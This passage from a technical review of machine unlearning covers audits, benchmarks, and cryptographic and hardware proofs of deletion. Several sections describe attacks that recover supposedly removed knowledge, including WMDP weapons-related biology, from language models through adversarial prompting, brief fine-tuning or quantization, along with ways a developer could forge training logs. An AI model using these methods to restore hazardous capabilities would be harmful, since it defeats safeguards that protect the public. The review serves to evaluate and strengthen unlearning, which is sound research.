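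### Why the certified methods measured near zero

For noisy fine-tuning, the audit measured an ε of approximately zero at every setting, including one with a claimed ε of 100,000. A bound that large permits practically any leak, so the guarantee can't explain the measurement. The method may be far more private than its proof shows, or the audit may have been too weak to find a leak.

The test's design limited how large an ε it could detect. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the pool into only six batches of 750 images, and the auditor tried to identify the right three from 20 possible combinations. Even if the auditor had succeeded in all 100 runs, the formula would have given an ε of only about 3.2, so the test couldn't have refuted a claim of 10 or 100,000. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, where each batch was a single image, the corresponding maximum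 is about 1,000. This difference could explain part of the contrast between the two groups, although the results for the certified methods were also well below 3.2.

The audit used so few batches because the noise hid the effect of any one batch, and smaller batches would have left the auditor guessing. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to judge batches one by one after a weakened, uncertified version of noisy fine-tuning, they measured 0.112 with batches of 750 images and 0.007 with batches of 100.

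They also tested two certified methods on models with convex losses, where they expected the measured and claimed ε to be closer. At a claimed ε of 5, the audit measured 0.29 for one method and 1.45 for the other. At a claimed ε of 100, it measured 2.3 and 10.2. With 200,000 test points, the audit could measure at most about 10.2.

A removal method can also get a low measured ε by damaging the model. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues increased the noise in the Hessian-based method from 0.001 to 0.01 per weight, the measured ε fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%. The model in the rewind-to-delete test was only about 4% accurate before any removal, because the method's guarantee requires a slow form of training. It had learned little from its data, so there was little to remove. An audit result is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy before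 and after the removal.

Results for one dataset may not hold for another. The measured value for ascent on the forget set was 0.17 on Shakespeare but about 80 on CIFAR-100. A developer who had tested it only on Shakespeare could have concluded that it removes data almost perfectly. The Shakespeare test had a lower maximum value, about 34, but that doesn't explain a result near zero, since the value for plain fine-tuning was 16.1 in the same test.

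### Deletions that an evaluation misses

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, studied whether an evaluator can recognize a deletion that has actually happened. They trained 502 models on photographs of pets and aircraft, leaving out one chosen image at a time. Each model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The training that followed never used the chosen image, so the deletion was exact for that stage. A membership test had to detect that the image was missing while raising a false alarm on at most 5% of the models that had trained on it.

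The test missed many of these deletions. It initially used only the part of the network's internal activity that determines the predicted label, which has 36 dimensions for the pet photographs. For 7.8% of the images, it detected the deletion only when it used more of the network's activity. It detected the deletion of one cocker spaniel photograph with 256 dimensions, but raised too many false alarms with 384 or more. It missed the deletion of a bulldog photograph at every number of dimensions tried.

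An evaluator may miss a deletion because the image made little difference to the model. In that case, the evaluator can't tell whether the developer deleted the image or did nothing.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how many different deletions one set of measurements can reveal. Suppose that an evaluator takes d measurements of a model and calculates a weighted sum of them for each of n records. The sum for a record should be large when that record is deleted, and at most a fraction ρ of that size when any other record is deleted. This requires

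d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 records, the evaluator needs 256 measurements if ρ = 0 and at least 73 if ρ = 10%. As the number of records n grows, this bound levels off at 1/ρ², but a second bound keeps growing with the logarithm of n. For requests to delete K records at once, the second bound grows with K · ln(n/K), so going from single records to groups of 1,000 in a dataset of a million raises it 500-fold. The proof covers only weighted sums of shared measurements, so an evaluator who combines them in more complex ways might need fewer.

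An artificial task shows that an audit can miss a deletion because of what it measures. A model learned to produce all 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, each of which appeared once in the training data. The evaluator then drew 1,020 samples from a model retrained without one pair, such as the red circle. Counting colours and shapes separately did not reliably identify any of the 256 deletions, because a model retrained without the red triangle, for example, produces equally few red shapes. Counting pairs in the same samples revealed every deletion.

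Luo and colleagues then used the pair counts to test removal methods. A method handles a request if the evaluator recognizes the deletion at least 90% of the time and mistakes any other deletion for it at most 5% of the time. Retraining handled every request. The best approximate method handled 98% of the requests with 16 pairs, 29% with 64 pairs and 17% with 256 pairs. The failures came mainly from damage to data that should have been kept. Two methods, for example, almost eliminated the requested pair but distorted the probabilities of the others so much that the evaluator couldn't tell one deletion from another. With more computation, five of 28 configurations handled all 256 requests, but each needed 800 training steps, as many as retraining. A developer who has tested a method on a few forget sets therefore can't assume it works for every request.

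Reliable recognition also takes many trials. In a simulation with 256 pairs and exact deletion, the observed error rates were good enough for every pair after 512 trials per deletion. But when Luo and colleagues required confidence intervals that held for all pairs together, no pair passed at 512 trials, and it took 4,096 for all of them to pass.

An audit can also miss an incomplete deletion. Suppose someone asks for two records to be deleted and the developer deletes only one. If the evaluator has compared the full deletion only with deletions of unrelated records, a score that reacts to just one of the two requested records passes the check. Luo and colleagues tested all 120 possible pairs of 16 records and required that no other deletion produce more than 25% of the full score. Every pair met this limit when compared only with unrelated deletions, but none did when the comparison also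 included deletions of one requested record and one other, even with the best possible weights. To check that a developer has deleted a whole forget set, an evaluator therefore has to know what a model looks like when only part of the set has been deleted.

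## Attempts to recover removed knowledge from language models

An audit of data removal needs a list of records and many models trained with and without them. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous biology usually has neither, because the knowledge may come from thousands of documents and one training run is too expensive to repeat. No certificate covers "knowledge of a subject" either. Certified unlearning applies only to listed records, and erasure proofs apply only to a labelled concept and simple classifiers. Most claims about large models therefore rest on a more direct test, which is to try to recover the knowledge from the model. Like an audit, this test can refute a claim but can't confirm it.

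### What the benchmarks count as success

The best-known benchmarks are TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

| Benchmark | Material to remove | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each | On these questions, the model resembles one that never trained on them |
| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels | The model doesn't continue the texts word for word or answer questions about them, and membership inference gives the same result as for a retrained model |
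| WMDP | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls towards the 25% of random guessing |

Researchers also check that the model keeps its other abilities. For TOFU, they first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, so they know exactly what it learned and can train a reference model without the forget set. WMDP usually has no reference model, because the network learned the subject during its main training run.

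A lower score does not always mean better unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, where answers score up to 100 for sharing words with the right answer. A model retrained without the novels still scores 28.9 on questions about them, probably because the retain set contains fan-written articles on the same stories. Plain gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, scores 0 both on these questions and on the material the model should have kept, so it has broken the model.

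TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, is the p-value from a statistical test for a difference between the modified model and the reference model. For each question, the test uses the ratio of the probability a model assigns to wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a correct one. A score near 1 means that the test detected no difference in these ratios, but the modified model may still give the right answer when asked.

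The format in which answers are scored can also change the verdict, so a developer can get a favourable result by choosing the format. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked a model from which developers had removed the biology knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. They put an automatically optimized string of characters in front of each question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model wrote out its answer. They also tested how easily a suitable prompt could extract answers before and after removal. With one removal method, extraction became harder when the model chose a letter, but tended to become easier when it wrote the answer in words.

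### Recovery by prompting

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much removed knowledge someone who can only type prompts could recover from a Llama model with three billion weights. The study comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, which summarized it in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* They compared six removal methods on TOFU. Two change only the model's input. With 20 authors to remove, these two methods' Forget Quality fell below 0.01, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four, which fine-tune the model.

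A second language model wrote the prompts in eight styles, including role play and false claims of authority, and revised those that failed. A third model rated each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and a rating above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Removal method | Forget Quality | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
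| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None | – | 87.5% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model to disfavour the original answers. RMU pushes the network's internal activity on the chosen topic in a random direction. Three of the four methods have near-perfect scores on the standard test, yet all four leak the targeted information almost as often as the model with nothing removed. Even the plainest prompting style, which mainly asked for the full factual answer, produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases.

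These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge survived. The attacks covered only two authors and 40 questions. When a person checked ten responses, the automatic verdict was right in seven. It had counted two invented answers as leaks and missed one correct answer. Some facts are also easy to guess. The study's main example is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never trained on him might well give the same answer, but Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for such a model. Other recovered facts are much harder to guess, such as his winning the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The study therefore refutes the claim that these facts were gone, but doesn't establish what share remained.

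Asking plain questions in seven other languages recovered removed knowledge in only 2.95% of cases, by a different measure based on shared words. A developer who tested only translated questions could have reported that almost nothing was recoverable.

### Recovery with access to the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for removing dangerous biology knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They saved versions at different stages and attacked each of the resulting 65 models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the weights or internal activity. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the methods. The last column rates the quality of the model's ordinary answers before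 any attack.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. It never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood it, but TAR had left the model barely able to write fluently.

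Che and colleagues recommend testing models with fine-tuning attacks even when the weights stay secret, because nobody can try every prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat additional prompt attacks, which the UK AI Security Institute had withheld from the rest of the team, on 60 models. Fine-tuning thus gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover, but not an upper limit, since the withheld attacks recovered more on five models.

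A collapse in accuracy doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make 100 successive removals from a model with six billion weights. At a moderate learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set brought them back to 80.0% and 65.0%. This fine-tuning didn't include the retain set, so the abilities behind it must have survived almost intact. At a learning rate six times higher, both accuracies fell to zero and recovered only to about 2% after the same fine-tuning, because the removals had ruined the whole model. Accuracies after removal were similarly low in both cases, but the average shift in the network's internal activity was more than ten times larger in the ruined model. Inspecting the network could therefore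 have distinguished the two cases before any relearning.

Removed personal data can also be recovered from the tokens a model ranks as least likely. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, insurance numbers and postcodes for 400 people, then used five fine-tuning methods to remove some of this data. After one form of gradient ascent, the model mostly answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. Hu and colleagues still recovered up to 97% of the removed postcodes by using the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to identify as at the top. A model that had never seen the postcodes would not be expected to rank the correct characters last.

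### The objection that relearning teaches the facts again

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that relearning consistently brings back much of the removed knowledge. Feng and colleagues object that many of these attacks may themselves teach the model that knowledge. If so, a model's correct answers after an attack don't show that it still had the knowledge beforehand.

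Training on material other than the forget set can also raise accuracy on the forget set without recovering removed knowledge. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not know the invented authors. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should not help with another, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. These patterns can account for some of the increase when accuracy on TOFU's forget set rises after training on its retain set.

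Even a prompt can supply the answers that an attack appears to recover. An attack string of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold at most about 1,500 bits of information. Storing the correct letters for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that a string of this length could in principle contain everything the attack seemed to reveal, though this doesn't show that the string held the answers. They propose that testers report an "injection budget", the amount of information an attack could supply.

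Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that largely avoids the problem:

1. The tester collects facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. The developer removes all of them from the model.
3. The tester fine-tunes the model on four-fifths of the facts.
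4. The tester asks only about the remaining fifth.

The model can't learn the held-out facts from the fine-tuning, so if it can recall them afterwards, they were still in its weights. Deeb and Roger tested three removal methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights. They divided its accuracy on the held-out facts after removal and fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from the main training run, including historical dates and WMDP questions, this ratio was at least 88% whenever the removal had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

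The ratio overstates the share of facts that survived, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost every fact would still have a ratio of 31%. In that case, a ratio of 88% means the modified model scores about 70%, which is far above guessing.

The results were different for random birth years that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high ratio, but the other two methods were below 35%, which is close to what guessing would produce. As a control, they ran the same attack on a model that had never been trained on these birth years, and it reached at most 31.2%. No such control exists for real historical events, because every large language model has been trained on text about them. Benchmarks that first train a model on invented facts, as TOFU does, may therefore make removal look more durable than it is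 for knowledge from the main training run.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) addresses the objection by using relearning texts that give no direct information about the test questions. *Representational Inertia* (2026) restored removed knowledge by copying internal activity from the original model into the modified one, so the original may have supplied the answers. A control that used only the modified model also recovered some of the knowledge, so some of it had survived in that model.

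The objection weakens many individual figures, especially on TOFU, but not the general finding. It also can't explain all of Che and colleagues' results, because one training step could hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

### Reversal by accident

Removed knowledge can return without any attack. Many users quantize a model, rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place before quantization and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

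To round a group of weights to N bits, the software uses steps of size

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding steps are 25 wide at 4 bits and about 1.6 wide at 8 bits. Suppose removal changed a weight from 3 to 5. Both values round to 0 at 4 bits, which erases the change, but they round to about 3.1 and 4.7 at 8 bits, which preserves it. Removal methods usually alter the weights very little to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can easily undo their changes.

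Quantization uses no information about the forget set, so it can't have taught the model anything. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the Harry Potter novels confirm this. After one form of gradient ascent, the model scored 13.0 for continuing the books word for word, and quantizing it to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. The same quantization lowered the score of a model retrained without the novels from 14.3 to 13.6.

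They also tested a remedy that makes larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With it, the score after rounding was 16.4, but the rounded model's score for knowledge it should have kept was 35.5, compared with 51.3 without the remedy. Hu and colleagues found that rounding recovered little of their invented personal data, so how much rounding recovers depends on what the developer removed.

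Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where the forget and retain sets overlap, fine-tuning on text with little relevance to the removed subject also restored some knowledge of it, and more closely related text restored more. A customer who adapts a model to her own documents could therefore restore dangerous knowledge without knowing that anyone had removed it.

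### Methods that held up better

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that helps explain why removal is so fragile. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the reference model's in both languages, so any test of outputs would have shown near-perfect removal. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network with random weights, trained to copy the reference model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

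This suggests a way to make removal last. The developer first suppresses the unwanted skill by an ordinary method, then trains a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried a damaged copy of the suppressed model in place of a fresh network:

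damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random weights

The copy is undamaged when α = 0 and is a fresh network when α = 1 and β = 1. More damage makes relearning slower but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much computation as the retraining.

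The procedure has no certificate, although it damages and then repairs a network as noisy fine-tuning does. The proof for noisy fine-tuning doesn't apply because the repair uses outputs from a model that trained on the forget set.

Every such result holds for a particular budget:

| Method | Model | Relearning budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (Che and colleagues) | 8 billion weights | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples | WMDP biology accuracy rose from 28% to 36%, but the model had lost its fluency |
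| Updates to selected weights (Xu and colleagues) | 6 billion weights | Half of the retain set | Forget-set accuracy rose from 37.8% to 46.9%, compared with 78.9% originally |
| Distillation into a damaged copy (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million weights | 500 steps at several learning rates | Close to a model trained on filtered data |
| Distillation into a damaged copy (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion weights | Seven attack set-ups on WMDP | Slower relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 points |

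On the larger model, other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well as distillation did. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because they distilled the model on too little data, only 0.015% as much as was in its original training set. In the small-model tests, two other methods meant to resist relearning did worse than distillation, and their protection weakened considerably as the attacks became longer.

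Xu and colleagues describe their result as "seemingly" irreversible, and the caution is justified. In this test they restricted the attack to retained or unrelated data, but in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The removal also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation for the fragility. Most methods change the directions in which a network's internal activity varies most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets the weaker directions, which most methods leave almost untouched. Less knowledge returned after relearning than with earlier methods, on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on a set of historical dates. Because those earlier methods break easily, the comparison doesn't establish how much effort a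 determined attacker would need. Filtering the training data in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues did, still has the strongest published record.

### What a failed attack shows

If an attack recovers facts that it could not have supplied and that nobody could guess, the model still contained them, and a single such recovery refutes a claim of complete removal. A failed attack only puts an upper bound on how often the same kind of attack would succeed.

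Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. At the boundary,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is approximately 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 0 successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If people make a million such attempts, up to 10,000 could succeed.

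The attempts also have to be independent, which is rarely true of tests on language models. Gupta and colleagues collected 320 responses per method, from eight styles of prompt and 40 questions about two authors. Suppose that none had leaked. The upper limit would depend on what counts as a separate attempt:

| Independent attempts | Number | Highest rate compatible with no leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Every response | 320 | 0.9% |
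| Every question | 40 | 7.2% |
| Every author | 2 | 78% |

If the eight prompts for one question tend to succeed or fail together, the first row is too optimistic. If a method either removes everything about an author or nothing, only the last row is justified. To make a claim about authors in general, the tester has to draw many authors at random.

The limit also applies only to attempts of the same kind as those tested. Sending 300 random prompts reveals little about an adversary who keeps revising a prompt until it works, and nothing about one who fine-tunes the weights. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the accuracy of the model protected by circuit breaking only from 26% to 28%, but a few steps of fine-tuning raised it to 66%.

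## Records and cryptographic proofs that a procedure was run

Besides testing the finished model, a developer can provide a log of the training steps, a statement signed by protected hardware, or a cryptographic proof that a certain program ran on certain data. Such evidence can establish what the developer did, which the weights alone can't.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from a model's weights that a record was removed, because training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average.

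Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a record x is (w − x)²/2, so the gradient is w − x. The training data are the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 6. The batches {2, 6} and {3, 5} both have an average gradient of w − 4. The developer alternates between them with a step size of 0.5, which takes the weight from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4. Then the person who contributed the 6 asks the developer to delete it. The developer does not change the model and presents a log in which every step used {3, 5}. Every step in this log is arithmetically correct, even though the model was also trained on {2, 6}.

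Honest retraining on 2, 3 and 5, using each equally often, would have brought the weight to around 3.33. One can therefore reach 4 without the 6, but only by choosing batches that produce that value.

Thudi and colleagues use the term forging for reproducing a training update, within some tolerance, with a batch from a different dataset. Large batches make forging easier because average gradients vary less than the gradients of single examples. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples lies within a distance r of the overall mean with probability at least 1 − σ²/(br²). For any tolerance above zero, a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can extend almost any dataset so that its updates can be forged from a completely different dataset. In experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues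 drew random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were about 10⁻⁶ from the original weights.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer's only auditable claim to unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm. This undermines any claim based on one modified network being close to one retrained network. The (ε, δ) definition avoids this problem because it compares procedures, but anyone relying on the guarantee still has to know that the developer ran the certified procedure.

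### How hard forging is in practice

Several researchers have questioned whether a forger can match the original updates closely enough. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update, and these can be checked quickly on a saved version of a model. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that all 55 tested versions of three small image networks were unforgeable in this sense. Adding numbers in a different order caused differences of only 10⁻¹⁴, but these made training runs diverge within five epochs.

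A verifier can insist on an exact match only when using the original hardware and software, because honest replays otherwise differ slightly from the log. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences for four networks with 1,600 to 5.7 million weights. At 32-bit precision on the same GPU, honest replays were at most about 10⁻⁶ from the logged weights after a step. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forger's errors were at least 10,000 times larger than those of honest replays, or about 100 times larger in BF16.

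A single deletion is easier to forge, because the forger has to replace only one example in each affected batch. When one example in a batch of 100 was forged in BF16, the error was sometimes no larger than in an honest replay. Forging worked better when the model's loss on the deleted example was low, because the example's gradient is then small and a substitute is easy to find. Early in training, the loss is usually high and forging tends to fail. The forger has to succeed in every pass over the data, since the example normally appears once in each.

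The verifier also has to choose a tolerance. For the digit network, honest replays differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different GPU model. In the software's deterministic mode, the difference was zero on the same GPU but 10⁻⁶ on the other. A verifier who allows only 10⁻⁸ may reject an honest developer with different hardware, but allowing 10⁻⁶ lets a forged record deviate a hundred times as much.

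A forger could also invent data. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, two different examples with ordinary labels never have the same gradient. For larger batches, there can be infinitely many batches with the same gradient. Their proof requires the first hidden layer to have fewer units than the batch has examples, and the construction doesn't ensure that pixel values stay within the permitted range. They conjecture that finding valid images this way is computationally infeasible.

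*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of data points whose gradient matches a given one to within ε. The bound shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which the gradient barely responds to changes in the data. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Random guessing would therefore almost certainly fail, and a forger would need unusual data that statistical tests might detect. However, a near-duplicate of the deleted record would match without this effort.

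These replies make it much harder to pass off a forged log. The central argument of Thudi and colleagues still holds, because the verifier needs the log as well as the final weights.

### Logs that an auditor can replay

A replayable log, or proof of learning, contains the saved weights, the batches and the training settings. An auditor loads the weights saved before a step, repeats the step and compares the result with the log. A match shows that the listed batch could have produced the update. The auditor needs access to the data and weights, a well-chosen tolerance, and assurance that training started from random weights. In the example with one weight, a "retraining" log that starts at 4 and uses {3, 5} once is also correct, but its starting weight already depends on the 6.

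Proving what data a model used means repeating every training step, which takes about as much computation as the training itself. Suliman and colleagues think this may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data. Spot checks take less computation but easily miss a single record. If a record appeared in 10 of 100,000 steps and the auditor repeats a random 1% of all the steps, the auditor has about a 10% chance of checking any of those 10. Saving the weights at all 100,000 steps would also take 200 terabytes for a model with a billion weights at two bytes each.

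In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh control the differences between machines so that a third party can repeat the training. This helps in choosing a tolerance, but the training still has to be run twice.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran on which data. Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the manufacturer and the program, and trust that the signing keys are secret. Because the processor runs the training directly, the overhead should be far lower than for a cryptographic proof. The method can therefore handle large models in principle, as long as the protected hardware has enough memory.

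Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that neither trusted hardware nor cryptography prevents forging by itself. In the example with one weight, the developer could train on {3, 5} at every step and get a valid signature for it.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't need to trust the developer's hardware or see the data:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the data and the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
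2. Software translates the training program into equations over whole numbers.
3. The developer produces a proof that the committed values satisfy all the equations.

The proof is succinct if checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the committed values. The auditor has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the translation into equations. Some systems also need a trusted one-time setup. The auditor must separately establish that the commitment covers all the data the developer used.

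Wang and colleagues use cryptographic proofs to show that a developer retrained a model with records removed. The developer commits to the dataset once and adds a hidden list of bits, one per record. A zero removes the record's contribution from every gradient, and the record stays out in later rounds. Outsiders learn neither which records the developer removed nor how many.

To prevent forging, a publicly verifiable random draw determines the batches. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a developer who chooses freely has about 3 × 10²³ possible batches, while the draw leaves 103 per pass. In the example, the chance that ten random pairs from 2, 3 and 5 would all be {3, 5} is 1 in 59,049. The draw should also fix the starting weights, and the developer must not be able to repeat it until the result is convenient.

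If near-duplicates of a deleted record stay in the retain set, even retraining that is actually carried out keeps their effect. Wang and colleagues propose flagging records whose gradients closely match those of the deleted one, but removing these too could infringe their owners' rights.

The main obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with earlier ones. The times in the table exclude separate commitment steps, which took up to an hour.

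| What the proof covers | Model | Weights | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Training with DP-SGD | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours (auditor takes part throughout) |
| One training step | MobileNet v2, images | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| One training step | VGG-11, images | 10.1 million | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
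| Test result on 512 tokens | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

Proving 10,000 steps of VGG-11 would take more than 100 days at 15 minutes per step. Wang and colleagues measured only single steps, with batches of at most 50 examples.

The proof in the last row is much faster because it covers a test result instead of training. The auditor chooses a test, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up separate measurements of the model's operations on synthetic inputs. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm a membership inference score without seeing the weights,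 but this wouldn't make the score better evidence of removal. *NanoZK* (2026) proves that a particular answer came from committed weights, which would let a user check that the model in service is the one that was audited.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it changes few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers updates to a small adapter added to a language model. In the paper's smaller setting, each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took under 0.2 seconds to check. A developer could use this method to show that the adapter was trained without the forget set, but the proof would not cover the base model's training.

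### Auditability as a design goal

Another approach is to build evidence of deletion into the removal method. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call a method auditable if the provider can measure a clear difference between its effects on requested and retained data. For each answer, the provider calculates the gap

G = average over tokens of (log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the modified model)

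and checks how well G separates the two sets. None of eleven removal methods did well on auditability, removal, retained ability and resistance to membership inference all at once on TOFU.

The first stage of the remedy trains the model until the gap G is at least 6 on the forget set, while keeping it near 0 on the retain set. At a gap of 6, each token of a deleted answer becomes on average about e⁶, or 400, times less likely. This makes the deletion easy to demonstrate, but an outsider who notices such unusual behaviour can infer that the record was once in the training data, and leakage did get worse after this stage.

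To hide the signal, the deployed system has the original model draft each answer, rejects drafts with a large gap, and retries while avoiding the rejected words. This improved resistance to membership inference, but the second stage is prevention rather than data removal, because the original model stays in service and is still influenced by all its training data.

The trained-in signal is also weak evidence of data removal. Retraining without an ordinary record may barely change the model's answers, so training in a gap of 6 would move the model further from the reference model. The gap shows that the provider treated the requested data differently, but only someone with both models can calculate it.

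Whether evidence of deletion conflicts with privacy depends on who sees it. A person who asks for deletion already knows that her record was in the data, so a proof sent only to her reveals nothing new about whose records were included. But a signal that anyone can find by querying the model reveals to others that her record was there. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem if they hide which records the developer removed, as those of Wang and colleagues do.

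A provider can make no real change to a model and still pass checks that rely only on the outputs it serves, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, so auditors need access to the model's internals. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a model can pass one check and fail another. The auditor should therefore choose the checks, because a provider could otherwise publish only the favourable result.

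### Correct execution of a weak method

A perfect record proves that an algorithm ran but doesn't show whether it removes anything. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), a user proves to a provider that she applied an agreed removal step to her personalized model, and the paper calls what the proof certifies "procedural correctness". The proof would be just as valid if the agreed step left the weights unchanged. Likewise, a developer could prove that the Newton step in the two-valley model was calculated correctly, even though the weight stays in the valley it reached because of the forget set.

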